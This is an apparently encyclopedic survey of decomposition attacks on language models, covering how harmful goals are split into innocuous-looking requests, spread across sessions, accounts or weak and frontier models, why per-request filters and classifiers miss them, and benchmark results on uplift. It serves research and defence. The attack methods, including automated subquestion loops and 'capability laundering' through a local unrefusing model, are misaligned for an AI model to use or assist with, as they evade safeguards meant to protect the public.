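# Splitting Harmful Goals into Harmless-Looking Requests to Language Models

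## What is a decomposition attack?

A decomposition attack is a way to get help with a harmful goal from a large language model, a program that answers written requests with text, computer code or, when it has access to other software, actions such as sending an e-mail. The companies that offer the most capable models (frontier models) train them to refuse requests for help with serious harm, and run further checks on requests and answers. To get round these protections, the attacker divides the goal into smaller requests, or subtasks, that each look acceptable, then combines the answers without showing the model the result. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) defines the attack as a set of requests that jointly accomplish the harmful goal, where none of them accomplishes it alone.

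### Split, ask, recombine

Decomposition is easiest to follow in a harmless project. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robotics project that a user splits into separate questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration. The user first works out that a small wheeled robot, for instance, needs power, movement and a way to detect walls, and turns each need into a question that stands on its own. The user then asks the questions separately. They might ask how much torque a motor needs to push two kilograms up a ramp, which type of battery copes with short bursts of high current, and how to calibrate an infrared distance sensor. Someone who saw only one of these questions would have no reason to think of a robot in particular, since the battery question could also come from someone repairing a cordless drill. Finally,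 the user combines the answers, matching the battery to the motor and mounting the sensor, to produce a design that none of the answers contained.

An attacker does the same with a goal that the model would refuse, and can automate most of the work. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure as a loop. A model under the attacker's control receives the forbidden question and writes a batch of subquestions, which go through any filters to the target model. The attacker's model extracts the relevant part of each reply, adds it to its notes, and uses those notes to write the next batch. After a set number of rounds, it answers the original question from the notes. Working in rounds helps because earlier answers can improve later questions, just as a hobbyist who has learned how much current the motor draws can ask a better question about batteries.

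A decomposition attack takes few requests, no more than a person would send a chatbot in an ordinary afternoon. Liao and colleagues split every goal into five questions, and the harmful tasks that Pramod and colleagues use take three to thirteen requests, with a median of seven.

Decomposition attacks suit only some harmful tasks. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, test a task only if the service refuses it when asked directly, the attacker's own model cannot complete it without the service, and each piece should pass a filter that judges it alone. The second condition matters because an attacker who could complete the task alone would gain nothing by splitting it. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, make a related point with an extreme case. A model will give anyone the letters of the alphabet, and every dangerous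 text consists of letters, but only a person who already has the text knows how to arrange them. The attacker therefore has to know enough to split the task and reassemble it, but still need the model's answers to complete it.

Someone or something also has to judge whether a subtask "looks acceptable". In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) gave each subtask, without the parent task or the other subtasks, to three guard models, which are separate models that label requests or answers as safe or unsafe. Under a different policy, some subtasks might be labelled differently. Many subtasks are dual-use, meaning that the same answer serves both legitimate and harmful purposes, so no single label is right for everyone who asks.

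### Where the pieces go

The simplest arrangement keeps all the subtasks in one conversation. The model and any monitor that reads the whole conversation then have the earlier requests in their input, and the attacker relies on neither connecting them to the goal. DecomposedHarm, a 2025 test set by Chen and colleagues that Pramod and colleagues build on, has this form. If the model is an agent, meaning it can call tools and act on files, databases or mail, the attacker may not need a separate step to combine the results. In the tasks of Kothamasu and colleagues, each step changes the system a little, and the harm appears only once all the changes are in place.

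An attacker can instead open a new session for each subtask, or use several accounts, so that every request arrives without a history. The outcome then depends on linkage, the service's ability to tell that several requests or accounts belong to one actor. Sun and colleagues distinguish linkable groups from access coalitions. A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the service can connect through accounts, timing or other records. An *access coalition* is the party that receives a set of answers and can pool them. If four coworkers share an office login but not their answers, their requests form one linkable group, but they are four separate coalitions. One person with four unconnected accounts is a single coalition whose requests form four linkable groups. The service's records show only the linkable groups.

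The remaining arrangement divides the work between models. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) observe that many malicious tasks have a part that is hard but harmless and a part that is easy but objectionable. The attacker sends the hard part to a frontier model, which is capable but refuses malicious requests, and the easy part to a weak model that does not refuse. Sometimes a person can split the task by hand. When the split is less obvious, Jones and colleagues have the weak model propose related harmless tasks, let the frontier model solve them, and give the solutions to the weak model as worked examples for the original task.

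Attackers can combine these arrangements. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) built a system in which a weaker model has the full objective and assigns narrow tasks to stronger agents. Each agent works in a separate context that represents a different user account.

### What it is not

Someone who carries out a decomposition attack is what Glukhov and colleagues (2024) call an inferential adversary, whose success depends on what they can work out from answers that break no rule. The model's developer might be content to publish every reply. Glukhov and colleagues contrast this with a security adversary, who uses jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) defines jailbreaks as adversarial prompts designed to get past a model's refusal training and elicit harmful assistance. A jailbreak aims at a forbidden answer,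 so it succeeds if the model produces that answer and fails otherwise.

Gradual escalation within a conversation looks more like a decomposition attack. In Crescendo, a method that Russinovich and colleagues published in 2024, the user opens with something innocuous and moves on by small steps, building on the model's own earlier replies, until the model produces what it would have refused at the outset. The last reply is still forbidden, so a filter that checked only that reply could still catch it. The same is true of DrAttack, also from 2024, in which Li and colleagues break one harmful prompt into fragments and have the same model reassemble and answer it. The splitting disguises the forbidden request but doesn't remove it from the exchange.

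Researchers do not consistently distinguish decomposition attacks from jailbreaks. Liao and colleagues list DrAttack among decomposition-based attacks, and *TwinGate* (2026), a paper on defences, uses the phrase "decompositional jailbreaks". A workable test is to call an attack some form of jailbreak if the harmful whole first appears in a model's output, and a decomposition attack in the strict sense if it exists only in the attacker's notes. This test is harder to apply to agents that carry out every step in one conversation, because their final action can be harmful in itself. Pramod and colleagues therefore mark the message in each of their recorded conversations where the agent first commits to something harmful.

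### The name and its history

Glukhov and colleagues described the idea in 2023 under the name "Mosaic Prompts", while arguing that filtering a model's output is a computer security problem that better machine learning will not solve. In a footnote, they credit Isaac Asimov with an earlier version of the idea, in which robots forbidden to harm humans each perform an innocent-looking part of a harmful act. In 2024, Jones and colleagues added a second, weaker model, and Glukhov's group automated the procedure and introduced the term "Decomposition Attacks".

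Researchers then turned to defence. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, produced test questions for measuring both the attack and the monitors that might catch it, and Chen and colleagues, with DecomposedHarm, studied monitors that follow a conversation as it grows. Most of the literature dates from 2026. *TwinGate*, published in April, addressed traffic that a service cannot trace to particular users. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues published a distributed agent attack in May, and Kothamasu and colleagues published DecompBench, a set of agent tasks, in June. In August, Liao's group and Sun's group each published work on requests that a service treats as unconnected. Pramod and colleagues published a benchmark in October that covers both decomposition and malicious instructions planted in an agent's tools. Over three years, research moved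 from single questions to agents, and from one user's conversation to answers pooled across many accounts.

### Where the safeguards sit

A commercial service stacks several safeguards. For a split task, what matters is how much of it each one has to work with.

Trained refusal is part of the model itself and acts on the model's input, which is normally only the current conversation. Classifiers work outside the model. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it described its classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity or biology, a less capable model answered instead. Classifiers can check the request, the answer or both. OpenAI says it checks all text and images that enter its image generator, then checks the finished picture before the user receives it. Checking text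 answers is awkward, as Sun and colleagues point out, because the service must either make users wait until the check is complete or start sending the answer and risk blocking it partway through. Guard models such as Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard do this kind of work by applying a written policy. Any refusal, filter or classifier that decides from the current request and its answer alone is a per-request safeguard, which the research literature often calls "stateless".

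A monitor reads an interaction and can flag or block it. Designs differ mostly in how much past activity they consider. A stateful monitor judges a request together with earlier ones. The version Brown and colleagues proposed in 2025 keeps a buffer of one user's past queries and responses, while the 2026 monitor by Brown and colleagues groups related material from many accounts. Companies have begun to do something similar. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra mentions a "safety context" that combines safety signals across conversations.

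Enforcement against accounts comes last. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists offline detection and threat disruption alongside refusals and classifiers, and says that accounts assessed as higher risk get a model that refuses a broader range of requests. Anthropic began requiring 30-day retention of all traffic on its most capable models, partly to defend against attacks that span many requests. Investigators working from such records can see more than anyone else, but they often find an attack late, and although closing the account stops further requests, the attacker keeps the answers already given.

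If the hobbyist in the robotics example asks each question in a separate session, an input filter receives only the question about batteries, and an output filter receives that question and its answer. A monitor limited to one conversation receives no more than the output filter, because the conversation contains only that exchange. Only an account-level monitor receives all three questions, and only if the hobbyist used one account.

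### How researchers keep score

*Attack success rate* is the share of harmful tasks that an attack completes. Jailbreak researchers usually use the phrase to mean the share of attempts that get a forbidden answer from the model. That measure would miss a decomposition attack, which can succeed without any single answer being forbidden. Sun and colleagues therefore count a success when the attacker has received every piece that the task requires.

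*Uplift* is what the attacker can do with the frontier model's help beyond what they could do without it. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues write it as a subtraction over a set of tasks T:

Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T)

Here r_attack is the share of tasks completed with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share the weak model completes alone. If the weak model completes 10 tasks in 100 and the two models together complete 45, the uplift is 35 percentage points. A high success rate on tasks the weak model could already do yields an uplift near zero. Glukhov and colleagues instead use multiple-choice questions and measure the gain in the attacker's confidence in the right answer. They divide the confidence after the attack by the confidence before it, take the logarithm, and multiply the result by the final confidence. A rise from 10% to 90% then counts for a hundred times as much as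 a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, though both are ninefold increases.

Suppose a monitor watches a service with 10,000 users, 10 of whom are attackers, and flags 8 of the attackers and 100 of the other users. Its *recall*, the share of attackers caught, is 80%. Its *false positive rate*, the share of harmless users wrongly flagged, is about 1%. Its *precision*, the share of flags that are correct, is 8 out of 108, or roughly 7%. On a test set in which half the users were attackers, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of almost 99%. Misuse is much rarer in real traffic than in test sets, so precision measured on a test set can be far higher than precision in real use. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues report recall at a fixed limit on false positives and avoid the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

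Many monitors give a suspicion score and flag anything above a chosen threshold. *AUC* is the area under the curve that plots recall against false positive rate as the threshold moves, so it summarizes performance over all thresholds. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. But a service has to pick one threshold, and a monitor with a good AUC can still have poor recall at a threshold high enough to keep false positives acceptably rare.

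Percentages from different papers are rarely directly comparable. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues count an attack as caught if the monitor denies any one of its harmful requests, and they measure false positives per conversation. Pramod and colleagues limit false positives to 10%. Sun and colleagues limit them to 0.5% for unrelated everyday traffic and 1% for matched benign requests, in which a legitimate user asks for the same help that an attacker needs.

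## Why is judging each request on its own not enough?

A safeguard that judges each request on its own can fail in two ways. It can misjudge a harmful text, as a spam filter does when it lets through a cleverly worded advertisement. It can also judge the text correctly and still miss the harm, because the harm lies in what the sender will do with the answer, which the safeguard doesn't know. Better classifiers reduce only the first kind of failure. Theorists have studied both kinds, and it is easy to mistake a result about misjudgement for a result about decomposition attacks, which exploit the second.

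### Filtering by meaning and by form

In 2023, Glukhov and colleagues described a filter as a rule that defines which of all possible texts are permitted. The filter leaves permitted texts unchanged and replaces any other text with a permitted one, such as "I am unable to answer". The provider can define the permitted texts by meaning, as in "no instructions for breaking the law", which requires interpreting each text, or by form, as in "no word from this list of slurs", which a simple search can enforce.

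Meaning is especially hard to judge when the text is a computer program, because what matters is how the program behaves when it runs. Glukhov and colleagues rely on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. It states that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, suppose a program silently runs another program and then prints a rude word. It prints the word only if the other program eventually stops. A filter that could always determine whether the word would appear could therefore determine whether any given program ever stops, and mathematicians proved long ago that no general procedure can do that. In this sense, filtering programs by meaning is *undecidable*.

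The theorem assumes machines with unlimited memory. In *Position*, a later version of the argument, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real computers, whose memory is limited. They base their practical case on virus detection, where malware writers work hard to defeat every test. Even with unlimited memory, undecidability only rules out a filter that classifies every program correctly. A filter could still classify nearly all of them correctly, or block whatever it can't verify, and many services would accept that.

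A second theorem in the 2023 paper holds for texts of limited length. Suppose the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user requests, and the user can decode the result. The coded text has the same content as the original, so a filter that works by meaning ought to treat them alike. But any permitted text stands for a forbidden one in some code. A filter without access to the user's code would then have to permit everything or nothing. This conclusion rests on the extreme assumptions that the model carries out any recoding without error and that the filter works from the answer alone. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not cover filters that also use the request.

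Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a related result using time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool that conceals a message until someone has done a fixed amount of computation. If a prompt hides a harmful instruction in such a puzzle, a model that runs for long enough can recover the instruction, but a filter that runs much faster cannot distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. The difference in speed is realistic, because services want filters that use less computation than the models they protect. The model in the proof is less realistic, and Ball and colleagues admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They reply that contrived weaknesses have caused real losses, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum smart contracts (programs that handle digital money) that took more than $60 million.

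The codes and puzzles both disguise a harmful text. A filter with the key, or with as much computing time as the model, could recognise it. In a decomposition attack, there may be no harmful text in any single request.

### Permitted pieces, forbidden whole

The argument that applies directly to decomposition attacks needs none of this machinery. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text w as

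w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a piece and S is the structure that arranges the pieces. In the robotics project, the pieces are the facts about torque, batteries and sensors, and S is the plan of the robot. A filter can check that each piece belongs to the permitted set. But S stays with the user, and if the user asks for each piece in a fresh conversation, the filter has no access to the other pieces either. It makes no difference whether the filter works by meaning or by form. A filter that never made a mistake would still pass every piece, because every piece really does belong to the permitted set.

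In principle, a provider could shrink the set of permitted requests and answers until no combination was harmful. If a service accepted only pre-approved requests and gave only pre-approved answers, its staff could check every combination up to some size. Glukhov and colleagues point out that the model would then amount to a large lookup table, and that the checking could be unreasonably expensive. With only 1,000 approved answers, there are more than eight trillion ways to choose five.

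They also show that even if a filter permitted only two answers, a user could in theory recover any text by asking yes-or-no questions about it. This is more a logical limit than a practical threat, because at eight questions per character, a page of 2,000 characters would take 16,000 requests. The model would also have to work out the forbidden text internally and answer accurately about it, and any filter on the requests would have to let the questions through.

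The composition argument also depends on the attacker already knowing S and which pieces to ask for, as the alphabet example showed. Glukhov and colleagues therefore accept that their attack won't always be viable and recommend assessing the danger case by case.

### Measuring what leaks

In 2024, Glukhov and colleagues distinguished security adversaries from inferential adversaries and scored each differently. A security adversary scores 1 if the model produces one of a set of target answers and 0 otherwise. An inferential adversary starts with a question and some beliefs about the answer, and scores higher the more the model's replies strengthen its belief in the correct answer. It may therefore learn a great deal from a model that never produces a target answer.

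Their measure of the inferential adversary's gain, *impermissible information leakage* (IIL), has a short formula, in which p is the attacker's confidence in the right answer:

IIL = p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives 0.9 × log 9, or about 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 gives 0.009 × log 9, or about 0.02. Without the weight p_after, both would score log 9, or about 2.20.

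The weight matters because people act on what they believe. An attacker with 90% confidence in the right answer will probably use it, while one with 0.9% confidence will almost certainly pick something else. Simply counting right answers would also miss gains in confidence that don't change the attacker's top choice, such as a rise from 30% to 45% for the right answer while a wrong option stays at 50%.

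Glukhov and colleagues tried the measure on WMDP (the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), a set of multiple-choice questions that researchers use as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. For their October 2024 preprint, they selected 35 biology and 64 chemistry questions that the guard model Llama Guard 3 labelled unsafe, so that a filter would block anyone who asked them directly. The target was Llama 3.1 70B, with filters on both requests and answers. The attackers were two much smaller models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and each attack on a question could use six requests. The researchers compared this method with PAIR, a jailbreak in which an attacking model keeps revising its prompt to get past the target's safeguards.

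| Method and attacking model | Leakage, biology | Leakage, chemistry | Flags per attack (biology / chemistry) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition, Mistral 7B | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Decomposition, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| PAIR, Mistral 7B | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| PAIR, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

For example, an attacker who starts with a blind guess among four options (25%) scores 0.95 if they end at 81% confidence and 0.43 if they end at 55%. With either attacking model, decomposition leaked more than PAIR and triggered the filters less often, although the chemistry difference for Mistral could easily be chance (p = 0.317).

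For the version published in 2025, Glukhov and colleagues enlarged the test to 126 biology, 283 chemistry and 335 cybersecurity questions, with four target models and three attacking models. Decomposition again extracted more information than PAIR on average. It sometimes failed because subquestions left out necessary context, for example by asking for the value of a variable in a program without including the program. Other subquestions repeated the original question, probably because it asked for an isolated fact that nobody could work out from smaller ones.

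These results are now mainly of historical interest. The models date from 2024, and the experts who developed WMDP did not consider its questions explicitly dangerous knowledge. The experiment is good evidence that information leaks through filters, but it did not test whether anyone could do harm with that information.

### A guarantee and its price

Glukhov and colleagues take their remedy from data privacy. Organisations once tried to protect people in a dataset by deleting their names, but a rare combination of other details could still identify someone. Differential privacy, introduced in 2006, adds controlled random noise to what an organisation releases, which limits how much anyone can learn about one person.

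The equivalent for a language model is a cap, ε, on the expected leakage from a request. The cap has to hold for every attacker in a specified range of starting beliefs, whatever they ask. Glukhov and colleagues meet it by withholding answers at random. Let L be the largest expected leakage that any single request could cause. The service gives its real answer with probability

t = ε / L

and otherwise returns a blank. (If L is already below ε, it always answers.) A blank teaches the attacker nothing, so the expected leakage is at most t × L, which equals ε. With L = 2 and ε = 0.1, t is 5%, and nineteen requests out of twenty get a blank.

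Leakage also adds up across requests, so the total over k requests can reach kε, or more if the answers depend on one another in ways the attacker's starting beliefs don't account for. Ignoring that excess, a service that wanted to limit total leakage to 0.1 over six requests would need an ε of about 0.017 for each, and would answer fewer than one request in a hundred.

Honest users get the same blanks as attackers. If a blank is worth nothing to them, the service keeps only a fraction t of its usefulness wherever it applies the mechanism. Glukhov and colleagues prove that every mechanism that meets the cap, including any that might waste less, limits what an honest user can learn to at most ε plus two other amounts: the part of their question that knowledge of the forbidden subject would not answer, and whatever the answer would teach an attacker about permitted conclusions.

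Suppose the design of the wheeled robot were forbidden knowledge, and someone repairing a cordless drill wanted a fact about batteries that is also part of that design. A mechanism that keeps the fact from the robot builder must also keep it from the person repairing the drill. The limit therefore hurts people whose needs overlap with the forbidden project, but it still allows a full answer to a question about baking bread, which has nothing in common with the design.

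No service could use random withholding as it stands. To set t, a service would need to know L, which means finding the worst case over every relevant attacker and every possible request. The total also depends on k, and a service can only limit k if it can tell which requests come from the same person. At t = 5%, an attacker who keeps repeating a question will get the real answer after twenty tries on average. The mathematics does establish the trade-off, which better engineering can reduce but not remove.

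### Better answers and composed risk

Per-request safeguards also leave room for a risk that comes with ordinary improvements in models. Liao and colleagues consider an attacker who sends k permitted questions in separate sessions and combines the answers. They call the probability that the result is forbidden the *composed risk*, and compare it for two models. One is the real model. The other is an ideal reference model that has learned the patterns in its training data perfectly. Their risk-transfer theorem limits the difference:

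|R_real − R_reference| ≤ √(kΔ/2)

Here Δ is the real model's *excess loss*, which measures how much worse it predicts a whole answer, on average, than the reference model does.

The proof has four steps. The excess loss Δ equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' answers, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The model gives its k answers independently, so the divergences add up to kΔ. Combining the answers cannot increase this total, because the attacker has only the answers to work from. Finally, Pinsker's inequality limits the difference in the probability of any outcome, including the forbidden one, to √(D/2), where D is the divergence.

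With five questions and Δ = 0.02, the limit is √0.05, or about 0.22. If the reference model's answers led to a forbidden result 60% of the time, the real model's answers would do so between 38% and 82% of the time.

As a model improves and Δ shrinks, its composed risk must lie closer to the reference risk, but it can approach from above or below. The limit therefore does not imply that risk rises with scale, as Liao and colleagues stress. If the training data lack the ingredients for a forbidden result, the reference risk may be close to zero, and the limit forces a better model's risk towards zero too. Separate evidence on scale comes from Liao and colleagues' experiments, in which larger models of the same family often gave an attacker more useful pieces.

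The theorem also gives no useful limit when Δ is large. With five questions, the limit reaches 1 at Δ = 0.4, and two probabilities can never differ by more than 1 anyway. Δ covers the whole answer, so an excess of 0.002 per token (a word or part of a word) adds up to 0.4 over 200 tokens. It is also unclear how well the reference model applies, because developers deliberately move models away from it by training them to refuse some requests that a model following the training data would answer.

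If the training data already contain the scattered parts of something dangerous, a model that learns to answer innocent questions almost perfectly will pose nearly as much risk as the data. A filter that judges each request on its own won't prevent this, because the model improves on answers that the filter permits.

### Would a better classifier be enough?

A much better classifier might stop attacks that exploit weaknesses in today's filters, but if it judges each request on its own, it can't distinguish an attacker from an honest user who sends the same words.

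Sun and colleagues built their test around this case. For its 91 tasks, which need 365 distinct pieces of functionality, they gathered 11,393 matched benign requests, about 31 for each piece. They varied which of the requests for a piece supplied the attacker's answer, while the others represented normal use. The same text could therefore be part of an attack in one run and an ordinary question in another. Any classifier that judges only the text, however large or well trained, gets the same input both times, so it must give the same verdict or block with the same probability.

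Reading the answer as well doesn't help, because the model produces it from the request, and neither shows who will use the answer or what they will combine it with. Asking users for their purpose doesn't help much either, because an attacker can copy an honest user's explanation as easily as the question.

A service could still block some of these requests and accept that it will refuse some honest users. Suppose it blocks each request with probability b, and the attack needs five pieces with no retries. The attack then succeeds with probability (1 − b)⁵. If the service blocks 1% of the requests, the attack succeeds 95% of the time. To cut that to 10%, the service would have to block about 37%, and it would refuse honest users who sent the same words just as often. A provider might accept that for a piece that few honest people want and that could contribute to a catastrophe. But if one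 in a thousand people who send a given text is an attacker, the best estimate any classifier can make from that text is a 0.1% chance that the sender is an attacker. The provider still has to decide whether stopping one attacker justifies refusing 999 other people.

The reply is right about poorly disguised pieces. In the 2024 WMDP experiment, decomposition with Mistral as the attacker triggered about one flag for every three attacks, so some of its subquestions looked suspicious. A better classifier could catch more of those. It might also force attackers to use smaller and more ordinary pieces, which take more skill to put back together. This would make attacks harder and could defeat attackers who barely understand the task.

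When honest people make the same requests as attackers, a service needs information from outside the request to tell them apart, such as what else the sender has asked, who they are, or what they do with the answers. Sun and colleagues prove that even a complete record of past requests may not be enough when attackers spread their requests over accounts that the service cannot link.

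## Do the combined answers give attackers abilities they lacked?

A fair test of uplift needs tasks that the attacker's own model fails at alone and that the frontier model refuses when asked directly, as in Sun and colleagues' test. The frontier model must also be able to do the tasks. Otherwise, a failed attack might only show that the task was beyond both models.

Few of the older safety tests meet these conditions. Brown and colleagues (2025) tested fairly weak models on the chemical, biological and cybercrime parts of HarmBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. With a simple jailbreak, most of these models scored above 80%, so a frontier model could add little. WMDP, the question set that Glukhov's group used to measure leakage, is unsuitable because frontier models answer its questions anyway. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused fewer than one in a thousand.

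The comparison also has to isolate the frontier model's contribution. When researchers give the attacker's model access to the frontier model along with software for keeping notes and running commands, they can't tell how much of any improvement came from the frontier model. They have to test the attacker's model with the software alone, then add the frontier model and change nothing else.

### The first demonstration

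In 2024, Jones and colleagues tested whether two models together could write programs with deliberate security flaws. They had Claude 3 Opus produce 100 programming problems with three possible flaws each, for a total of 300 tasks. For each task, they used one of three Claude 3 models to write a secure program and a weak model to edit the flaw into it. GPT-4 then judged whether the edited program performed its task and contained the flaw.

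| Weak model | Best success rate alone | Best success rate with a Claude 3 model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 11% |
| Llama 2 13B | 0% | 4% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3% | 43% |
| Mistral 7B | 24% | 50% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 25% | 31% |

Llama 2 70B and Claude 3 Opus together succeeded on 43% of the tasks. Claude 3 Opus alone succeeded on none, because it refused, and Llama alone never got much past 3%. Llama reached that figure when it did both steps itself, so splitting the task alone does not explain the gain, which also required a more capable model to write the program.

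The size of the gain depended heavily on the weak model. In a plain-language summary for the 2025 conference version, Jones and colleagues write that combinations sometimes outperform single models "by a factor of ten". That matches the result for Llama 2 70B, but Mistral 7B, which could already do a quarter of the tasks, only doubled its score. Mixtral gained six points at most, and nothing when paired with the smallest Claude model.

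The method also worked when the weak model had to find the harmless tasks itself, raising Mixtral's success rate on 130 hacking scripts from 11% to 22%. In a test with explicit images, an image generator and a weaker editing model together succeeded 14% to 54% of the time, depending on the kind of scene, while neither succeeded more than 12% of the time alone. Jones and colleagues labelled those images themselves, in shuffled order and without knowing which method had produced each one.

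The evidence for the code results is weaker because only GPT-4 graded the outputs. Jones and colleagues say that paying experts to check all 12,000 would have cost too much, and argue that a jump from 3% to 43% is too large for grading errors to explain. That argument is reasonable for the Llama result, but not for Mixtral's six-point gain. Another objection comes from Brown and colleagues, who found that later models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, don't refuse the example tasks that Jones and colleagues give, so an attacker using those models could request the tasks directly.

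### Questions chosen because models refuse them

Brown and colleagues built a set of questions to meet all the conditions for a fair test. At their request, GPT-4.1 readily rewrote WMDP questions into more dangerous ones, producing 4,800 candidates. They first kept the 4,042 for which several strong models, all willing to respond, gave the same answer. Safety-trained Claude models refused 1,227 of these. Finally, the researchers kept only questions that two weaker open models got wrong in at least four of five runs, which left 50 biology questions, about 1% of the original 4,800.

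The strong models, not an expert, set the answer key by agreeing on answers, so an error they shared would go unnoticed. Still, some evidence suggests that the questions measure real knowledge. Across ten models, scores on the new set correlated strongly with general ability in biology (a rank correlation of 0.94), while scores on WMDP's own biology questions hardly did (0.11).

The attacker's model was Qwen2.5-7B, which is small enough to run on an ordinary computer. It wrote the subquestions and worked out a final answer from the replies. Brown and colleagues also tried a version they had trained to write better subquestions. Every attack could call the target model up to twelve times. For comparison, the table gives the best of four jailbreaks.

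| Target model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Decomposition | Decomposition, trained version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 45.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 41.6% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 52.8% | 65.6% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 52.0% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 68.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 79.3% | 82.0% |
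| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 82.0% | 81.2% |

Decomposition had a large advantage only against GPT-5, which refused almost everything and also resisted the jailbreaks. Against less guarded models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini, a jailbreak worked at least as well. Attackers have most reason to split a task when direct requests and jailbreaks fail, so better defences against jailbreaks may make decomposition more attractive.

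The jump from 1.3% to about 50% overstates what GPT-5 contributed. GPT-5 scored only 1.3% when asked directly because refusals count as wrong answers, while an attacker guessing among four options would be right 25% of the time. Qwen scored between 28% and 33% when it answered the subquestions itself instead of sending them to a stronger model. Compared with that baseline, GPT-5's help added between 12 and 23 percentage points, which is substantial but at most about half the gain the direct comparison suggests.

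GPT-5 also answered only 48% of the subquestions. Many evidently did not look harmless enough to avoid its ordinary refusals, which blocked a good part of the attack, but the answers it did give were still enough to help the attacker.

Splitting a problem into steps can sometimes improve a model's reasoning, which could also explain the gain. Brown and colleagues tested this with WMDP questions, which the target model answers without refusing. Decomposition lowered accuracy on these questions compared with asking directly, but on the refused questions, more subquestions produced better results. The benefit must therefore come from knowledge that the strong model would otherwise have withheld, and the attacker recovers only part of it.

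Brown and colleagues also replaced Qwen2.5-7B with much stronger open models. Qwen3-235B answered 73% of the questions both alone and with GPT-5's help, and 85% with Gemini 2.5's help. Llama 3.1 405B gained far more from GPT-5, going from 34% to 71%, but it started low partly because it refused some questions, and an attacker who has the model's files can train those refusals away. The researchers spent less effort tuning these attacks, so the true gains may be somewhat larger. They also found smaller gains on a set of 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because models refused fewer of them.

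### A local planner with a frontier consultant

Recognising the right answer to a multiple-choice question takes much less ability than completing a project. *Divide, Consult, Conquer* (Russinovich, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) tested whole tasks. A model with its refusals removed runs on the attacker's own computer, where it is given the objective and does the work. When it gets stuck, it sends a narrow technical question to a frontier model, which starts each consultation with no memory of the previous ones. Russinovich and colleagues call this "capability laundering".

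The tasks came from two collections of security exercises, CyBench and BountyBench, with 43 usable tasks from each. CyBench contains competition puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden string of text. BountyBench uses known flaws in real software, and a solution must work on the flawed version and fail once the official fix is applied.

The test included a task only if the frontier model solved it within three attempts but refused it under an added safety policy, and the local model failed all three attempts with the full supporting software but no consultant. Each pair of models therefore has its own list of tasks. The table shows how many of these tasks the local model solved with a consultant's help.

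| Local model | CyBench, GPT-5.5 | CyBench, Claude Opus 4.8 | BountyBench, GPT-5.5 | BountyBench, Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 8 of 14 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 of 16 | 4 of 11 | 0 of 9 | 1 of 4 |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 6 of 21 | 6 of 15 | 0 of 22 | 0 of 13 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 2 of 21 | 4 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 1 of 8 |

Gemma-4-31B recovered most of its CyBench tasks, while a smaller Gemma model with access to the same consultants recovered few. On the more realistic BountyBench tasks, all the pairs combined had 9 successes out of 83, five of them from Gemma-4-31B.

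The refusals in this experiment came from the researchers' own policy, written instructions they added to the frontier models' input. Without it, GPT-5.5 solved 32 of the 43 CyBench tasks when simply asked, so a real attacker would not have needed to split those tasks. Russinovich and colleagues treat the policy as a measurement tool. They also included it in every consultation, so the narrow questions had to satisfy the same rules that had blocked the whole task. The results show that a model can refuse whole tasks under such a policy and still provide useful pieces of the solution. They are less informative about the safeguards that the companies themselves use for cybersecurity.

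Luck may also account for some of the recovered tasks. Suppose the local model has a 20% chance of solving a task on each attempt. It will fail three times in a row about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 51%), and the task then counts as beyond its ability. Three fresh attempts without a consultant would solve that task about half the time. Russinovich and colleagues ran the unaided model only before they selected the tasks, and they call the results "primarily descriptive". Lucky retries are unlikely to be common for every model, though, because Muse-Glimmer-30B had fresh attempts at 35 BountyBench listings and solved none.

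### How much the consultant added in biology

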